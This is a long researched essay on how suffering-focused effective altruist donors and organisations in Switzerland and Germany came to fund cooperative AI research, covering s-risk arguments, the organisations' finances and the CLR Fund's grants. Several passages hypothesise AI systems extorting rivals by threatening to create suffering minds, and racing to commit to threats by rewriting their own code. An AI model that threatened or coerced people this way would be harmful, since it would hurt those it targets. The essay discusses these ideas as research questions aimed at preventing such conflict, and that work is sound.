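# How Suffering-Focused Donors Came to Fund Cooperative AI

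## Who the donors and organisations are, and why suffering led them to AI conflict

In early May 2021 the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit foundation in Switzerland, committed $15 million to a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). CAIF funds research on cooperative AI, which aims to make AI systems better at cooperating with each other and with people, and to help people cooperate.

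The date and the sum come from *Polaris Ventures*, an EA Forum entry titled with the foundation's later name. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. The foundation is part of a small circle of Swiss and German donors and researchers in that movement who prioritise preventing suffering. Their decision to pay for research on how machines bargain needs explaining, because factory farms and untreated pain exist now, while in 2021 nobody had built the AI systems that worried them.

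The donors' concern about suffering led them to AI conflict through an argument that a handful of writers developed between 2011 and 2021. Most of these writers published with what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research charity that came out of the same circle as the donors.

### Suffering-focused ethics and s-risk

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or more lives. Lukas Gloor and Adriano Mannino argued for it in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016). In their first example, one planet is empty and 1,000 beings live in misery on another. A traveller who has time to visit only one can either create a million happy beings on the empty planet or give the 1,000 the means to live happily. Many people would help the 1,000, although going to the empty planet would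 result in a thousand times as many happy lives.

Most people who hold suffering-focused views think that other things matter too. Gloor and Mannino offer four separate intuitions, any of which can support a priority on reducing suffering on its own. In another of their tests, the reader chooses between a painless death now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss. People who refuse the week seem to think that no amount of later happiness can make up for suffering that bad.

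An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far" (Sotala and Gloor 2017, *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*). Baumann (2017) uses factory farming to illustrate how this could happen. Most people who eat meat do not want to hurt animals, but demand for meat, workable technology and indifference were enough to produce the harm. If people one day create enormous numbers of artificial minds that can feel, because such minds are useful, and care as little about them as about farmed animals, the same thing would happen on a far larger scale.

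In the August 2019 version of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor measure an s-risk against the suffering they expect in the future, whereas the older definition used past suffering. They also distinguish s-risks from existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. Their example is an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. They count this as an s-risk but hardly as an existential risk.

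### From s-risk to conflict between AI systems

AI conflict (costly threats, failed bargaining or fighting between AI systems or the parties they act for) barely appears in the earliest of these texts. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, an essay revised until 2019, Tomasik (2011) worried about people spreading wild animals to other planets, simulations containing creatures that can feel, and software similar enough to the brain's pain programs to feel pain. He put the chance that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70 per cent.

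In 2016, Althaus and Gloor ended their list of dangers with extortion: if one faction is compassionate and its opponent is not, the opponent could threaten to bring about something terrible. A year later, Sotala and Gloor listed extortion as one of several routes to s-risks. Baumann distinguished incidental s-risks, where suffering is a by-product of something useful, from agential ones, where somebody wants to cause harm out of sadism or during a conflict. CLR's later work relies on this distinction.

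By March 2021, the researcher Jesse Clifton ranked several agential s-risks among the largest, considering both severity and probability, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*.

Torges (2021) argued in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that if several very powerful AI systems exist at once and act for different parties, bargaining between them could fail catastrophically. Those parties might be rival companies, rival governments or, in the bad case, only the systems themselves. Torges also argued that aligning each system (getting it to pursue what its own principals want) does not sufficiently address this danger. For example, two perfectly loyal systems could still serve governments that are hostile to each other.

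Such rivals have to bargain, and bargaining can fail even when a deal would leave everybody better off. Take an invented case. Two systems contest something worth 100, a fight would cost each of them 10, and each would win half the time. Fighting is then worth 40 to each side, so any split that gives both more than 40 beats it. Now let each side believe that it would win 70 per cent of the time. Each expects 60 from a fight, no division of 100 gives both of them 60, and they fight. Clifton lists this sort of misjudgement about strength or resolve, which bluffing makes worse, as the first of five causes of conflict. The others are:

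- an inability to make binding promises;
- false alarms that lead one side to punish an attack that never took place;
- commitments that clash, as when two drivers heading for each other have both sworn not to swerve;
- a lack of interest in finding a deal, or an outright wish to do harm.

Only the last of these requires a system's goals to be flawed, so the others could trap even systems that serve their owners faithfully.

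Conflict can lead to suffering because threats target what the victim cares about. Sotala and Gloor describe a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that comes into conflict with an actor who cares about suffering. Even if it isn't cruel, it might create large numbers of suffering minds to extort that actor. They also note that giving an AI system a backup goal of reducing suffering could give other systems a reason to create suffering to coerce it.

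If the target of a threat gives in, the threatener has no need to carry it out. But if the target has committed never to give in and the threatener has committed always to follow through, the threatener causes the suffering, although both sides would have preferred a settlement.

Making such breakdowns rarer or less terrible therefore reduces s-risk. One CLR idea, proposed by Caspar Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann, is for an AI system to adopt a "surrogate goal", such as that nobody press a certain harmless button, and to react to threats to press the button exactly as it would to threats against its real goals. A threatener then has as much to gain from targeting the button, and if bargaining fails, the threatener presses it instead of causing real harm. This works only if the threatener cooperates, and Clifton cautioned that nobody yet understood surrogate goals well enough to say how promising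 they were.

People who put suffering first also had an older, more political reason to favour cooperation, because they are outnumbered by people who want humanity to survive and spread. Tasomik advised them to bargain with this larger group by accepting its future in space in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering. He also suggested that the two camps redirect the money they spend opposing each other to a project both approve of. Althaus and Gloor likewise told people worried about s-risks to cooperate closely with people working against extinction. Cooperative AI fits the description of such a joint project, though neither text proposes it. Clifton presented more cooperative AI as valuable for everybody who wants to shape the long-run future.

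At least one person close to the funding knew this literature early. Sotala and Gloor thank Ruairi Donnelly, later a central figure at the Swiss foundation, for his comments, and so does Baumann.

### Where a critic would part company

The moral premise is the easiest to reject. Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight will ask which of the two the future holds more of. Althaus and Gloor report that notable effective altruists privately estimated a ratio of a million to one in favour of happiness. Althaus and Gloor thought this far too high but accepted that the true ratio is above one, and plausibly well above it. In their view, the value of preventing extinction depends on how much happiness each person thinks it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. The intuition behind the two planets also faces a technical problem. Sotala and Gloor cite the philosopher Hilary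 Greaves, who found it remarkably difficult to formulate an acceptable theory on which creating new people is morally neutral.

The argument also rests on factual premises that may be false. Software may never feel anything. Baumann says most experts think digital sentience is possible in theory, but he calls it by no means certain. A single AI system might win outright and have no rival on Earth to threaten it. Or very capable systems might simply settle their disputes, since fighting wastes resources that both sides want. Whether they would is the central question for the whole line of research, and Clifton conceded that "some very smart people disagree" with him about it. He left the full argument for another occasion.

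A milder version of this objection is that people should align the first powerful systems and let those systems work out cooperation later. Clifton agreed that the systems would be better at it than people. But alignment might fail early, leaving no trustworthy system to take on the problem. Aligned early systems would still have to bargain with each other over the design of their successors, and competition might leave them too little time to work out cooperation.

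Althaus and Gloor, and separately Baumann, answer the charge of speculation by arguing that s-risks could come about in many unrelated ways, so one of them may be fairly likely even if each is not. This is a fair defence of worrying about s-risks in general, but it gives little support to the conflict route, which requires five things: several rivals, minds that can suffer, a target that cares, a threat to make them suffer, and a breakdown. If each has an even chance, assuming the ones before it, the probability of all five is about 3 per cent. The even chances are arbitrary, and a 3 per cent chance of astronomical harm may still be worth spending a great deal of money to prevent. But a donor who wanted to rank conflict above the other s-risks needed a reason beyond the number of ways things can go wrong.

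Better bargaining tools can also make threats more credible, since a system that can prove it will keep a promise can probably also prove it will carry out a threat.

People with no special concern for suffering also have reasons to want cooperative AI. Clifton argued that a war between AI systems could kill everyone, make other catastrophes more likely, or destroy so much that civilisation falls far short of its potential. He granted that the case is clearer for people who put suffering first, and pointed to two research agendas with other motives, *Cooperative AI* and *ARCHES*. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* presents avoiding s-risks as common ground for consequentialists, people who think in terms of duties, and virtue ethicists. But a donor without the suffering focus could accept every step above and still fund ordinary alignment work first, because an AI system that is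 indifferent to people seems a more likely disaster than one that extorts them.

### The organisations and the kinds of money

The organisations changed names and countries often enough to make their funding hard to follow. The dates below for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) come from an EA Forum entry and CLR's *Transparency* page, which also covers the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). The information about the move to London comes from *CLR's annual report 2021*. The claim that EAF was founded in Basel rests on a weaker source, the commercial grant directory Granted AI.

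| Organisation | Began | Names | Country | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAF | By 2016 | Successor to GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland | Switzerland | Charity that housed CLR until the end of 2021; ceased operations in 2025 |
| CLR | July 2013 | Foundational Research Institute until March 2020 | Germany (Berlin) in 2017; UK (London) since late 2019 | Research charity on s-risks; independent UK charity since the end of 2021 |
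| CLR Fund | 2018 | EAF Fund at first; later CLR Fund | Switzerland at first, under EAF; now UK | Small-grants fund with managers close to CLR |
| The Basel foundation | 2019 | Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR); Polaris Ventures from July 2022; later Macroscopic Ventures | Switzerland | Foundation that makes grants and investments |
| CAIF | May 2021 (announcement) | No change | UK | Grant-making charity for cooperative AI |
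| Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) | After a funding commitment of September 2021 | No change | US | Research lab at Carnegie Mellon University under Vincent Conitzer |

Two funders from outside the circle also gave money. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a large American grant-maker. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. CLR lists both among its institutional donors, along with Macroscopic Ventures and Community Foundation Ireland.

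A donor is a person who gives away their own money and can stop next year. A foundation holds assets, and its board decides how much to pay out. It can therefore make larger and longer commitments, but how much it can give depends on the value of those assets. A regranting fund, such as the CLR Fund, has few assets of its own. It collects gifts, and its managers choose who receives the money, so donors to the fund give up that choice. A research charity spends what it receives on its own staff and projects.

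Some organisations have more than one of these roles. CLR does research, but it also makes and recommends grants, according to its *About us* page. CAIF is itself a foundation, but it began with a promise of money from another one. The same money can therefore appear twice, once as a grant to an intermediary and again as the intermediary's grant to a researcher. Adding the two overstates how much reached the field.

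The $15 million announced in May 2021 was a public promise. A funder may pay such a sum over many years, attach conditions to it, or end up paying less, so the amount actually paid can be confirmed only from accounts or grant records. A funder's stated capacity is an even weaker guide to what it gives. Macroscopic Ventures says it deploys up to $100 million a year in grants and investments together, while the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry puts its 2025 grants at around $30 million.

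## Swiss and German donors before the AI grants, 2013–2018

The circle grew out of GBS Switzerland, a Basel association that was the Swiss chapter of the Giordano Bruno Stiftung, a German foundation that promotes secular humanism. In 2014, the association's student groups held 20 talks and meetings in Basel, 11 in Bern and 9 in St. Gallen, according to its successor, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). The association also ran two camps and published about 70 blog posts that year.

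At that point the circle was mostly asking people to give to charity and to choose the charity carefully. The Giordano Bruno Stiftung's *Effective Altruism* retold the philosopher Peter Singer's story of a passer-by who must ruin a 500-euro suit to save a drowning child. The argument is that anyone who would wade in should also give 500 euros to save a child far away. The foundation then listed six organisations worth supporting in 2014, none of which worked on AI. Four fought poverty and disease, one rated such charities, and one rated animal charities.

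The Foundational Research Institute (FRI), later renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), started in July 2013, with volunteers doing all its work. CLR reports that the institute had no expenses that year and spent $28,422 in 2014.

A second Basel association, Effective Altruism Switzerland, existed alongside GBS Switzerland largely for practical reasons. Donations to it became tax-deductible slightly earlier, so it received some large early gifts and employed some of the staff. EAF, whose charter dates from July 2015, replaced both. GBS Switzerland transferred its activities and funds to EAF that November, and Effective Altruism Switzerland dissolved in December. The charter commits EAF to improving the lives of as many sentient beings as possible and lists poverty, animal suffering, international cooperation and future technologies as areas of work, which covers almost everything the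 circle later did.

### Income and spending

EAF published its 2013 finances only as percentages. About 70 per cent of spending went on grants to other organisations, and about 25 per cent on Sentience Politics, a project that campaigned for animals, largely through Swiss ballot initiatives. Donations from individuals made up 93 per cent of income, and membership fees the rest.

The table below gives the later amounts in Swiss francs. A franc was worth roughly a dollar at the time. The rows measure different things because the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) changed what it reported. The first three come from its transparency page and the last from plans it posted in December 2017.

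| Year and measure | Total | Research (FRI) | Animals | Community and outreach | Fundraising | Grants to other charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, donations by use | 795,369 | 29,204 (4%) | 112,524 (14%) | 110,894 (14%) | 47,812 (6%) | 494,935 (62%) |
| 2015, spending | 1,119,338 | 72,261 (6%) | 112,431 (10%) | 131,413 (12%) | 75,166 (7%) | 728,067 (65%) |
| 2016, donations to EAF's own projects | 1,250,293 | 491,016 (39%) | 225,317 (18%) | 330,264 (26%) | 203,694 (16%) | Not included |
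| 2018, planned budget for own projects | 953,679 | 318,188 (33%) | 137,257 (14%) | 268,571 (28%) | 229,664 (24%) | Not included |

GBS Switzerland did its research together with FRI, so adding the 2014 research figure to the $28,422 in CLR's accounts would probably count some money twice.

In 2014 and 2015, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) and its predecessors passed almost two thirds of the money they received on to other charities. German and Swiss donors often could not deduct gifts to foreign charities from their taxable income. They could instead give to EAF or its predecessors and name the charity they wanted to support. EAF could not legally promise to forward the money, but in practice it followed donors' wishes. The service raised over €19 million between 2014 and 2021, according to EAF's projects page.

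Assuming earlier years resembled 2017, most of this money probably went to poverty relief, such as bed nets and deworming pills. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Annual Review 2017* reports that about 90 per cent of that year's tax-deductible gifts, which totalled more than a million dollars, went to charities fighting poverty. Another 5 per cent went to animal and environmental groups, and 5 per cent to AI safety research and projects that support other charities. The foundation itself ran little poverty work apart from a ballot initiative to raise Zurich's aid budget.

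Research on suffering in the far future received about 10 per cent of the money not granted to other charities in 2014 and 18 per cent in 2015. The increase in 2016 was much larger. According to that year's accounts, donors who earmarked their gifts for one of EAF's projects sent 14 per cent to FRI, and more than a third each to animals and to fundraising among poker players. Donors who left the choice open gave CHF 877,918, and the board put half of that into FRI. This suggests that EAF's organisers were keener on s-risk research than the donors who specified a purpose. The evidence is only moderately strong, because the board also took donors' preferences into account, and a large donor can express a preference in conversation without earmarking a gift.

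FRI received donations faster than it could spend them. In 2016 it received CHF 565,148 and spent CHF 245,154, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Annual Financial Statement 2016*. It spent CHF 105,020 on salaries and more than CHF 55,000 on travel and accommodation, a lot for a research group of that size. More than half of the year's income went into reserves. A year later FRI had enough money for 16 months and was seeking only CHF 60,000 more, while EAF's project on wild animal suffering had enough for one month and was short CHF 160,000.

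By then EAF as a whole had, in its own judgement, grown too fast. Its staff rose from about 12.5 full-time posts to 25 during 2016, then fell to 18.5 in 2017. Half of that reduction came from making Sentience Politics independent. Its research arm became a separate body, the Sentience Institute, which EAF helped to start with $60,000. Wild-animal research stayed at EAF for the time being, funded only by donations earmarked for it.

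FRI still had wide interests. Its plans for 2018 included population ethics, decision theory, and cooperation between agents in different parts of a multiverse. The last item listed was how to stop superintelligent AI systems from causing suffering in conflicts.

In December 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation announced a 2019 budget of $925,000 for about twelve full-time posts, with research and grants as its priorities. It was handing most of its community work to other organisations and did not plan to expand its fundraising. It had also stopped accepting gifts earmarked for a single project, except perhaps very large ones, so a supporter who cared mainly about the Zurich initiative would also be paying for s-risk research.

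### The poker players

The circle's best-known source of money was professional poker. Liv Boeree, a well-known player, recalls in *My Philanthropic Journey* that some "effective altruist philosophers from Bern University" approached her and her poker friends in 2014. In a radio report, Goldstein (2014) named one of the philosophers as Adriano Mannino, whom Boeree travelled to Switzerland to meet over dinner. She told Goldstein that the group had "completely sold" her on the idea.

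That July they launched Raising for Effective Giving (REG) at the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas. Players promised a share of their winnings to recommended charities. The EA Forum's *Raising for Effective Giving* credits four players as founders: Boeree, Igor Kurganov, Phil Gruissem and Stefan Huber. Around 50 professionals joined within months. The organisers thought poker players would be receptive because they already make their living by calculating the expected value of uncertain bets, the same skill used in choosing a charity by its expected results.

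REG depended on a few very large gifts. In 2017 Boeree and Kurganov won a team event and gave away half of the $273,964 prize, and Ben Pollak donated $105,000 after finishing third in the main event. EAF also signed up the two biggest online poker sites. PokerStars gave about $230,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, both of which worked on risks from AI. 888poker gave $90,000 to charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Attempts to copy the model in e-sports, fantasy sports and finance failed.

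Donations were far larger in 2018. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Review of fundraising activities of EAF in 2018* records a total of $9,968,506 donated to other charities through REG and the tax service. Over half, $5,437,174, came from a December campaign in which a group of donors matched what others gave.

EAF estimated that $5,545,762 of the year's total would not have reached good charities without its work. For the December campaign, it counted all the matching money, reasoning that the matchers had learned about effective altruism through REG, but only a small part of what other donors gave. For the tax service, it used a formula that assumes the sum people give falls in proportion as giving gets more expensive. Under this formula, a donor with a marginal tax rate of *t* who gives *A* with the deduction would have given *A* × √(1 − *t*) without it. At the German rate EAF used,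 33 per cent, somebody who gave €100 would otherwise have given about €82, so EAF took credit for €18. The treatment of the matchers is weaker, because some of them might have found the same charities through other routes. EAF acknowledged weaknesses in its method in general and called the figure its best guess.

Poker probably contributed little directly to research on s-risks. EAF puts REG's lifetime total at more than $14 million from over 500 donors, with over $6 million for global poverty, over $3 million for animals and over $3.5 million for risks from emerging technologies. These are gifts to outside charities. When EAF revised its totals for 2014 and 2015, it removed donations to REG and to EAF itself, so there were some, but the amount is unclear. REG certainly gave the circle practice at talking to rich people who were comfortable with odds, and a reputation in the wider movement.

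### The organisers

The people who ran these projects also ran most of the later institutions. Mannino was the first prominent figure of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) and its president. When he resigned from the board, EAF cited among the reasons strategic differences with its management, his wish to focus on research and writing, and possible conflicts of interest with new projects he planned to co-found. By June 2017 his co-author Lukas Gloor was president. *Effective altruism*, by Caviola, another co-founder and former director, lists a talk on the subject at St. Gallen as early as 2012.

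Jonas Vollmer had trained in medicine and economics. He was EAF's vice-president from 2015 and later its executive director, and Stefan Torges joined him as co-director in 2018. According to his own profile, Vollmer went on to run CLR and then EA Funds, a set of grant-making funds in the wider movement.

There is much less evidence of what Ruairi Donnelly, later of the Basel foundation and the crypto exchange FTX, did in these years. Apart from commenting on drafts about s-risks, his only documented role in the circle before 2019 was an unpaid seat on EAF's board, which he joined in 2016. He had no authority to sign for the foundation, which only Gloor and Vollmer could do, jointly. But as a board member he shared responsibility for EAF's money around the time the board was directing half of EAF's unrestricted donations to FRI.

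Most of the other 2017 board members had helped work out the case for reducing s-risks. They included David Althaus, Max Daniel, Caspar Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann. Oesterheld and Baumann were the two researchers behind the idea of surrogate goals, and Daniel's conference talk in Boston that year brought s-risks to the wider movement's attention. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was the main outsider. In December 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk listed its five trustees as Vollmer, Daniel, Baumann, Torges and Linh Chi Nguyen. Three of them had been on EAF's board in 2017, and a fourth had been EAF's co-director.

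This overlap is normal in a small movement, where few people share an unusual moral view and even fewer will do unpaid committee work for it. It also meant that the researchers helped decide how much money went to research.

### Named and anonymous donors

The publicly named donors gave mostly through REG. They were Boeree, Kurganov, Pollak, the 2014 world champion Martin Jacobson, and the two poker sites. Much less is public about who paid for EAF's own staff and research. The 2016 financial statement attributes EAF's income to "private donors" without naming them. The foundation's *ANBI Information*, a disclosure for Dutch tax purposes from its years in Basel and Berlin, states that most of EAF's funding came from supporters who had pledged a percentage of their income, and that EAF received no significant sums from institutions.

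This suggests a broad base of people each giving a modest share of their salary. But in its December 2018 plans, EAF disclosed that "a very small number of donors" provided 80 per cent of its funding. The two statements could both be true if a few of the people who pledged had very high incomes, or if the pattern of giving changed in the meantime. EAF did not name these donors, and the concentration of its funding in 2018 is no evidence that they were the people who later backed the Basel foundation.

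EAF also tried to create donors. It counted people choosing well-paid careers to fund work on s-risks as a success, and estimated that the career changes following about 80 coaching sessions in 2018 would bring it at least $400,000 in future donations. It also advised wealthy people, and expected its 2017 consultations to lead to gifts of $10–20 million to effective charities the following year. It left that money out of its own fundraising figures because it thought most of it would probably have been given anyway. Those donors are also anonymous, and it is unclear how much they eventually gave. A year later, EAF reported that most of its promising talks with major philanthropists had so far produced little, with some exceptions. It had also spent about 100 hours testing whether people in the blockchain world would give, and decided not to continue.

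By the end of 2018 EAF had $1.4 million in reserve, enough for 18 months, and told undecided donors that its improved finances were a reason to give elsewhere that year. It had money for its own researchers but wanted to support individual scholars and little-known research groups as well, and it admitted that its old way of raising money suited them badly. A poker player deciding where to donate could check GiveWell's case for bed nets in an evening, but an unknown doctoral student working on bargaining between AI systems had no such evidence to offer. EAF wrote that it had been too slow to change course and had begun to that year by starting a small-grants fund.

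## The small-grants fund and the turn to AI conflict, 2018–2026

The fund opened in November 2018 with $68,638 and the aim of reducing the worst s-risks from AI. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Launching the EAF Fund* listed decision theory, AI alignment, general strategy research and AI governance as top priorities, and put the theory and history of conflict in a second tier. Conflict wasn't yet the fund's main subject, but the organisers wanted research on decision theory partly because it might make clashes between AI systems less likely.

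The EAF Fund's first managers, Lukas Gloor, Brian Tomasik and Jonas Vollmer, expected to give away between $400,000 and $1.5 million in the first year. When the fund held its first open call for applications the following summer, it had about $800,000 available (EAF Fund 2019). The grants it began paying in 2019 totaled only $223,247.

The fund, later renamed the CLR Fund, had enough money but too few people to fund. That September it gave $39,200 to the Wild Animal Initiative, although the managers thought the work did not contribute to their main priorities. They said they had approved the grant partly because they had so much money available.

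### How the managers decide

Tobias Baumann, Emery Cooper and Stefan Torges now manage the fund. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund*, they decide by simple majority. They accept applications year-round from individuals, charities and universities. Universities may add no more than 10 per cent for overheads. To avoid a conflict of interest, the managers may not fund CLR or its affiliated projects.

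At the launch, the organisers wrote that no senior academics could judge a proposal by its expected effect on s-risks, because there was hardly any academic research on the subject. They planned to consult specialists on narrower questions, but the managers had to judge for themselves what mattered. From 2020, they could also refer to a long document that explained this.

### The research agenda

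*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) set out the research that CLR wanted. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as farming or industry did. Clifton wanted to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between such systems, or between people who use them. He expected AI systems to differ from human negotiators in that they may be able to make more credible promises, rewrite themselves or build successors, and predict each other by inspecting each other's workings.

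Clifton's account of bargaining starts from the political scientist James Fearon's three explanations of why rational states go to war. Two of them, private information and the inability to make binding promises, reappear in Clifton's 2021 list of causes. Clifton largely dismisses the third, that the states can't divide what they are fighting over, using an example from another political scientist, Robert Powell. Two evenly matched rivals again want something worth 100 and expect 40 each from a fight, but this time they can't split the prize. If both trust a computer simulation of the fight, they can let its result decide who gets the prize and avoid the losses from fighting, so the gamble is worth 50 to each.

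This works only if both sides agree about the odds of winning. When each side knows its own strength but not the other's, a peaceful settlement has to offer each side what it would accept if it were as strong as it could be. In the model Clifton cites, such a settlement exists only if war would do enough damage.

A threatener gains nothing by carrying out a one-off threat after the target has refused, so a rational target will expect a bluff. The target can't assume this if the threatener can bind itself in advance, as an AI system might do by changing its own code. Rival systems might then race to commit first, each hoping that the other will back down.

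Being able to read each other's code could also help. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each gains by cheating. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and neither gains by switching to a program that cheats, because the other program would then cheat too. Clifton points out that somebody still has to verify that the machine does what its program outputs.

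The agenda also includes a worked example of surrogate goals, Oesterheld and Baumann's harmless decoys for threats. In Clifton's numbers, the target loses 5 if it gives in to a threat. If it refuses and the threatener follows through, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. The threatener loses only 1.9 by attacking the surrogate goal, so it prefers to threaten that, and if bargaining fails the target has no real loss instead of a loss of 10. However, the target may want a second surrogate to protect the first, then a third, and could end up giving away far more than it would with just one.

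**Learning agents.** Much of the agenda concerns reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Clifton sketches how two such agents could cooperate:

1. They agree on a formula for judging how good an outcome is for both of them together.
2. They adopt the behaviour that scores best on it.
3. Each watches for cheating and switches to a punishment if it detects any.

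Agents can come into conflict because they use different formulas to choose a deal. For example, one deal might gain the first agent 10 and the second 1, while another gains them 5 and 4. Adding the gains favours the first deal, by 11 to 9, but multiplying them, as in John Nash's bargaining solution, favours the second, by 20 to 10. An agent that uses one formula might see the other agent's behaviour as cheating and punish it. Permanent punishment can sustain cooperation in theory, but Clifton calls it extremely dangerous and suggests training agents to respond more forgivingly.

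**Decision theory.** Clifton uses a puzzle adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and can't talk to each other. Each can add $2 to everybody else's payoff or $5 to their own. Taking the $5 leaves a person $5 better off whatever the others do, but if everyone takes it they get $5 each, and if nobody does they get $38 each. Causal decision theory counts only a choice's effects, so it recommends the $5. Evidential decision theory also counts what the choice reveals about how similar people will choose, so it can recommend giving the others $2 each. AI systems that run similar code might face this choice often.

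Clifton extends the idea to "acausal" cooperation between agents that can never communicate, possibly in distant parts of the universe. He suggests that getting AI systems to reason correctly about these cases might matter even more than giving them the right goals, because so many agents could be involved. This part of the agenda depends on the most contested assumptions, including that causal decision theory is wrong, which many philosophers would deny.

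Clifton shared the worry that better commitment tools could make threats more effective. He added that Cold War strategists may have done harm by using idealised models of rational behaviour. He accepted that theory about rational agents might be of little use for understanding the opaque systems that machine learning produces.

### The plan to build a field

Late in 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) announced in its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* that it would build a field around "bargaining in artificial learners". It wanted to recruit machine-learning researchers as well as effective altruists. CLR planned to start with its own research so that it would have examples to show potential grantees. Its staff would publish research on basic technical problems and finish a shared set of tools for running experiments, and grants would then encourage others to do similar work. CLR was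 also considering a separate machine-learning lab and an institute at a university.

The fund had $576,879 at the end of November 2020. CLR had found open application rounds "not to be very valuable so far", so it planned to investigate particular fields and look for people to fund. Some of its staff had also begun advising the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a much richer new foundation, though the fund stayed separate. CLR's other main topic for 2021 was malevolence, including how AI systems might come to want to cause suffering. It did less of this work than it had hoped because a key staff member was ill for most of the year.

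### The 46 grants

The table shows amounts in thousands of US dollars and counts each grant in the year of its first payment. The exchange rate is $1.33 per pound, as implied by CLR's accounts for December 2021, and $1.11 per euro for one small grant. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| First paid | Grants | Total | AI conflict and cooperation | Decision theory | Animals, minds and ethics | Other AI research and policy | General study and careers |
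|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | 53 | 0 | 27 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 | 6 | 223 | 20 | 82 | 39 | 78 | 5 |
| 2020 | 5 | 354 | 228 | 0 | 97 | 0 | 29 |
| 2021 | 7 | 531 | 510 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| 2022 | 8 | 202 | 0 | 13 | 30 | 69 | 90 |
| 2023 | 5 | 101 | 50 | 13 | 0 | 39 | 0 |
| 2024 | 10 | 175 | 16 | 0 | 27 | 19 | 113 |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 46 | 1,648 | 824 | 136 | 219 | 211 | 257 |

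The fund's grants total about $1.65 million over eight years, less than CLR's own budget of $1.83 million for 2021 alone. The seven grants first paid in 2021 come to $530,819, although the fund paid the last instalment of one, to the researcher Samuel Martin, in May 2022. The three most recent grants come to about $7,900: $1,300 for research on emergent misalignment (when narrow training makes a model behave badly much more widely), $5,000 for modelling harmful scenarios, and £1,200 for work on acausal interactions between AI agents.

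Half the money went to work on AI conflict and cooperation. Classifying the grants takes judgement, since a scholarship holder may work on several topics. Counting Caspar Oesterheld's $100,000 as decision theory, for example, would lower the share to 44 per cent. The pattern over time is clearer, with the share rising from about 7 per cent in the first two years to 64 per cent in 2020 and 96 per cent in 2021, then falling to about 14 per cent from 2022 onwards.

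The fund's concentration on AI conflict lasted about two years. In *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) wrote that it would use the fund mostly to support individuals in its own community. By then the much larger foundation that CLR advised had committed money to cooperative AI, so the small fund probably mattered less for that purpose. The reason for the collapse after 2024 is harder to establish. The fund still had CHF 597,000 at the end of 2021, but that figure does not show how much it had four years later.

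An older version of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* page reported eight grants in 2023, totalling $132,500, but the current list has five with payment dates that year, worth about $101,000. Some of the others may have been approved in 2023 and paid later.

About 42 per cent of the money paid for people's studies, so the fund was partly a way of training researchers. Its results include their later careers as much as their papers.

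### Five grants and what came of them

The five grants below make up 40 per cent of all the money the fund has given. The managers published their reasons for each grant, along with some doubts.

The largest grant, $251,060, went to the University of Michigan in October 2021 for two years of work under the computer scientist Michael Wellman. He planned to extend a method in which researchers simulate many contests between strategies and analyse the results as a game, and to apply it to software that bargains. The money covered a graduate student, part of Wellman's and a senior scientist's time, travel and computing.

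The managers hoped that his papers would draw other machine-learning researchers to bargaining problems and that those researchers would use his tools. They disagreed about "the ultimate merit of this line of research" but decided it was "a bet worth taking". In his favour, he was an established academic who took risks from advanced AI seriously and came from outside CLR's circle.

Wellman stayed involved in the subject. He co-authored *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, with Clifton, Oesterheld and others. His co-authorship doesn't prove that the grant paid for any of that work, or that he would have left the field without the grant.

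Caspar Oesterheld received $50,000 in 2021 and later another $50,000 while doing a doctorate in computer science at Duke University. The managers recorded no doubts and wanted to give him more time for research and visits to collaborators, particularly because he was likely to move to a new lab at Carnegie Mellon University that matched his interests.

His best-known contribution to the agenda, a 2020 workshop paper with Vincent Conitzer on safe Pareto improvements, came before the grant. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the instructions people give their AI representatives that leaves nobody worse off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. Surrogate goals are one example. The fund later gave $15,277 and £2,000 to two other people to develop the idea, so the paper led to more research, but not as a result of the scholarship.

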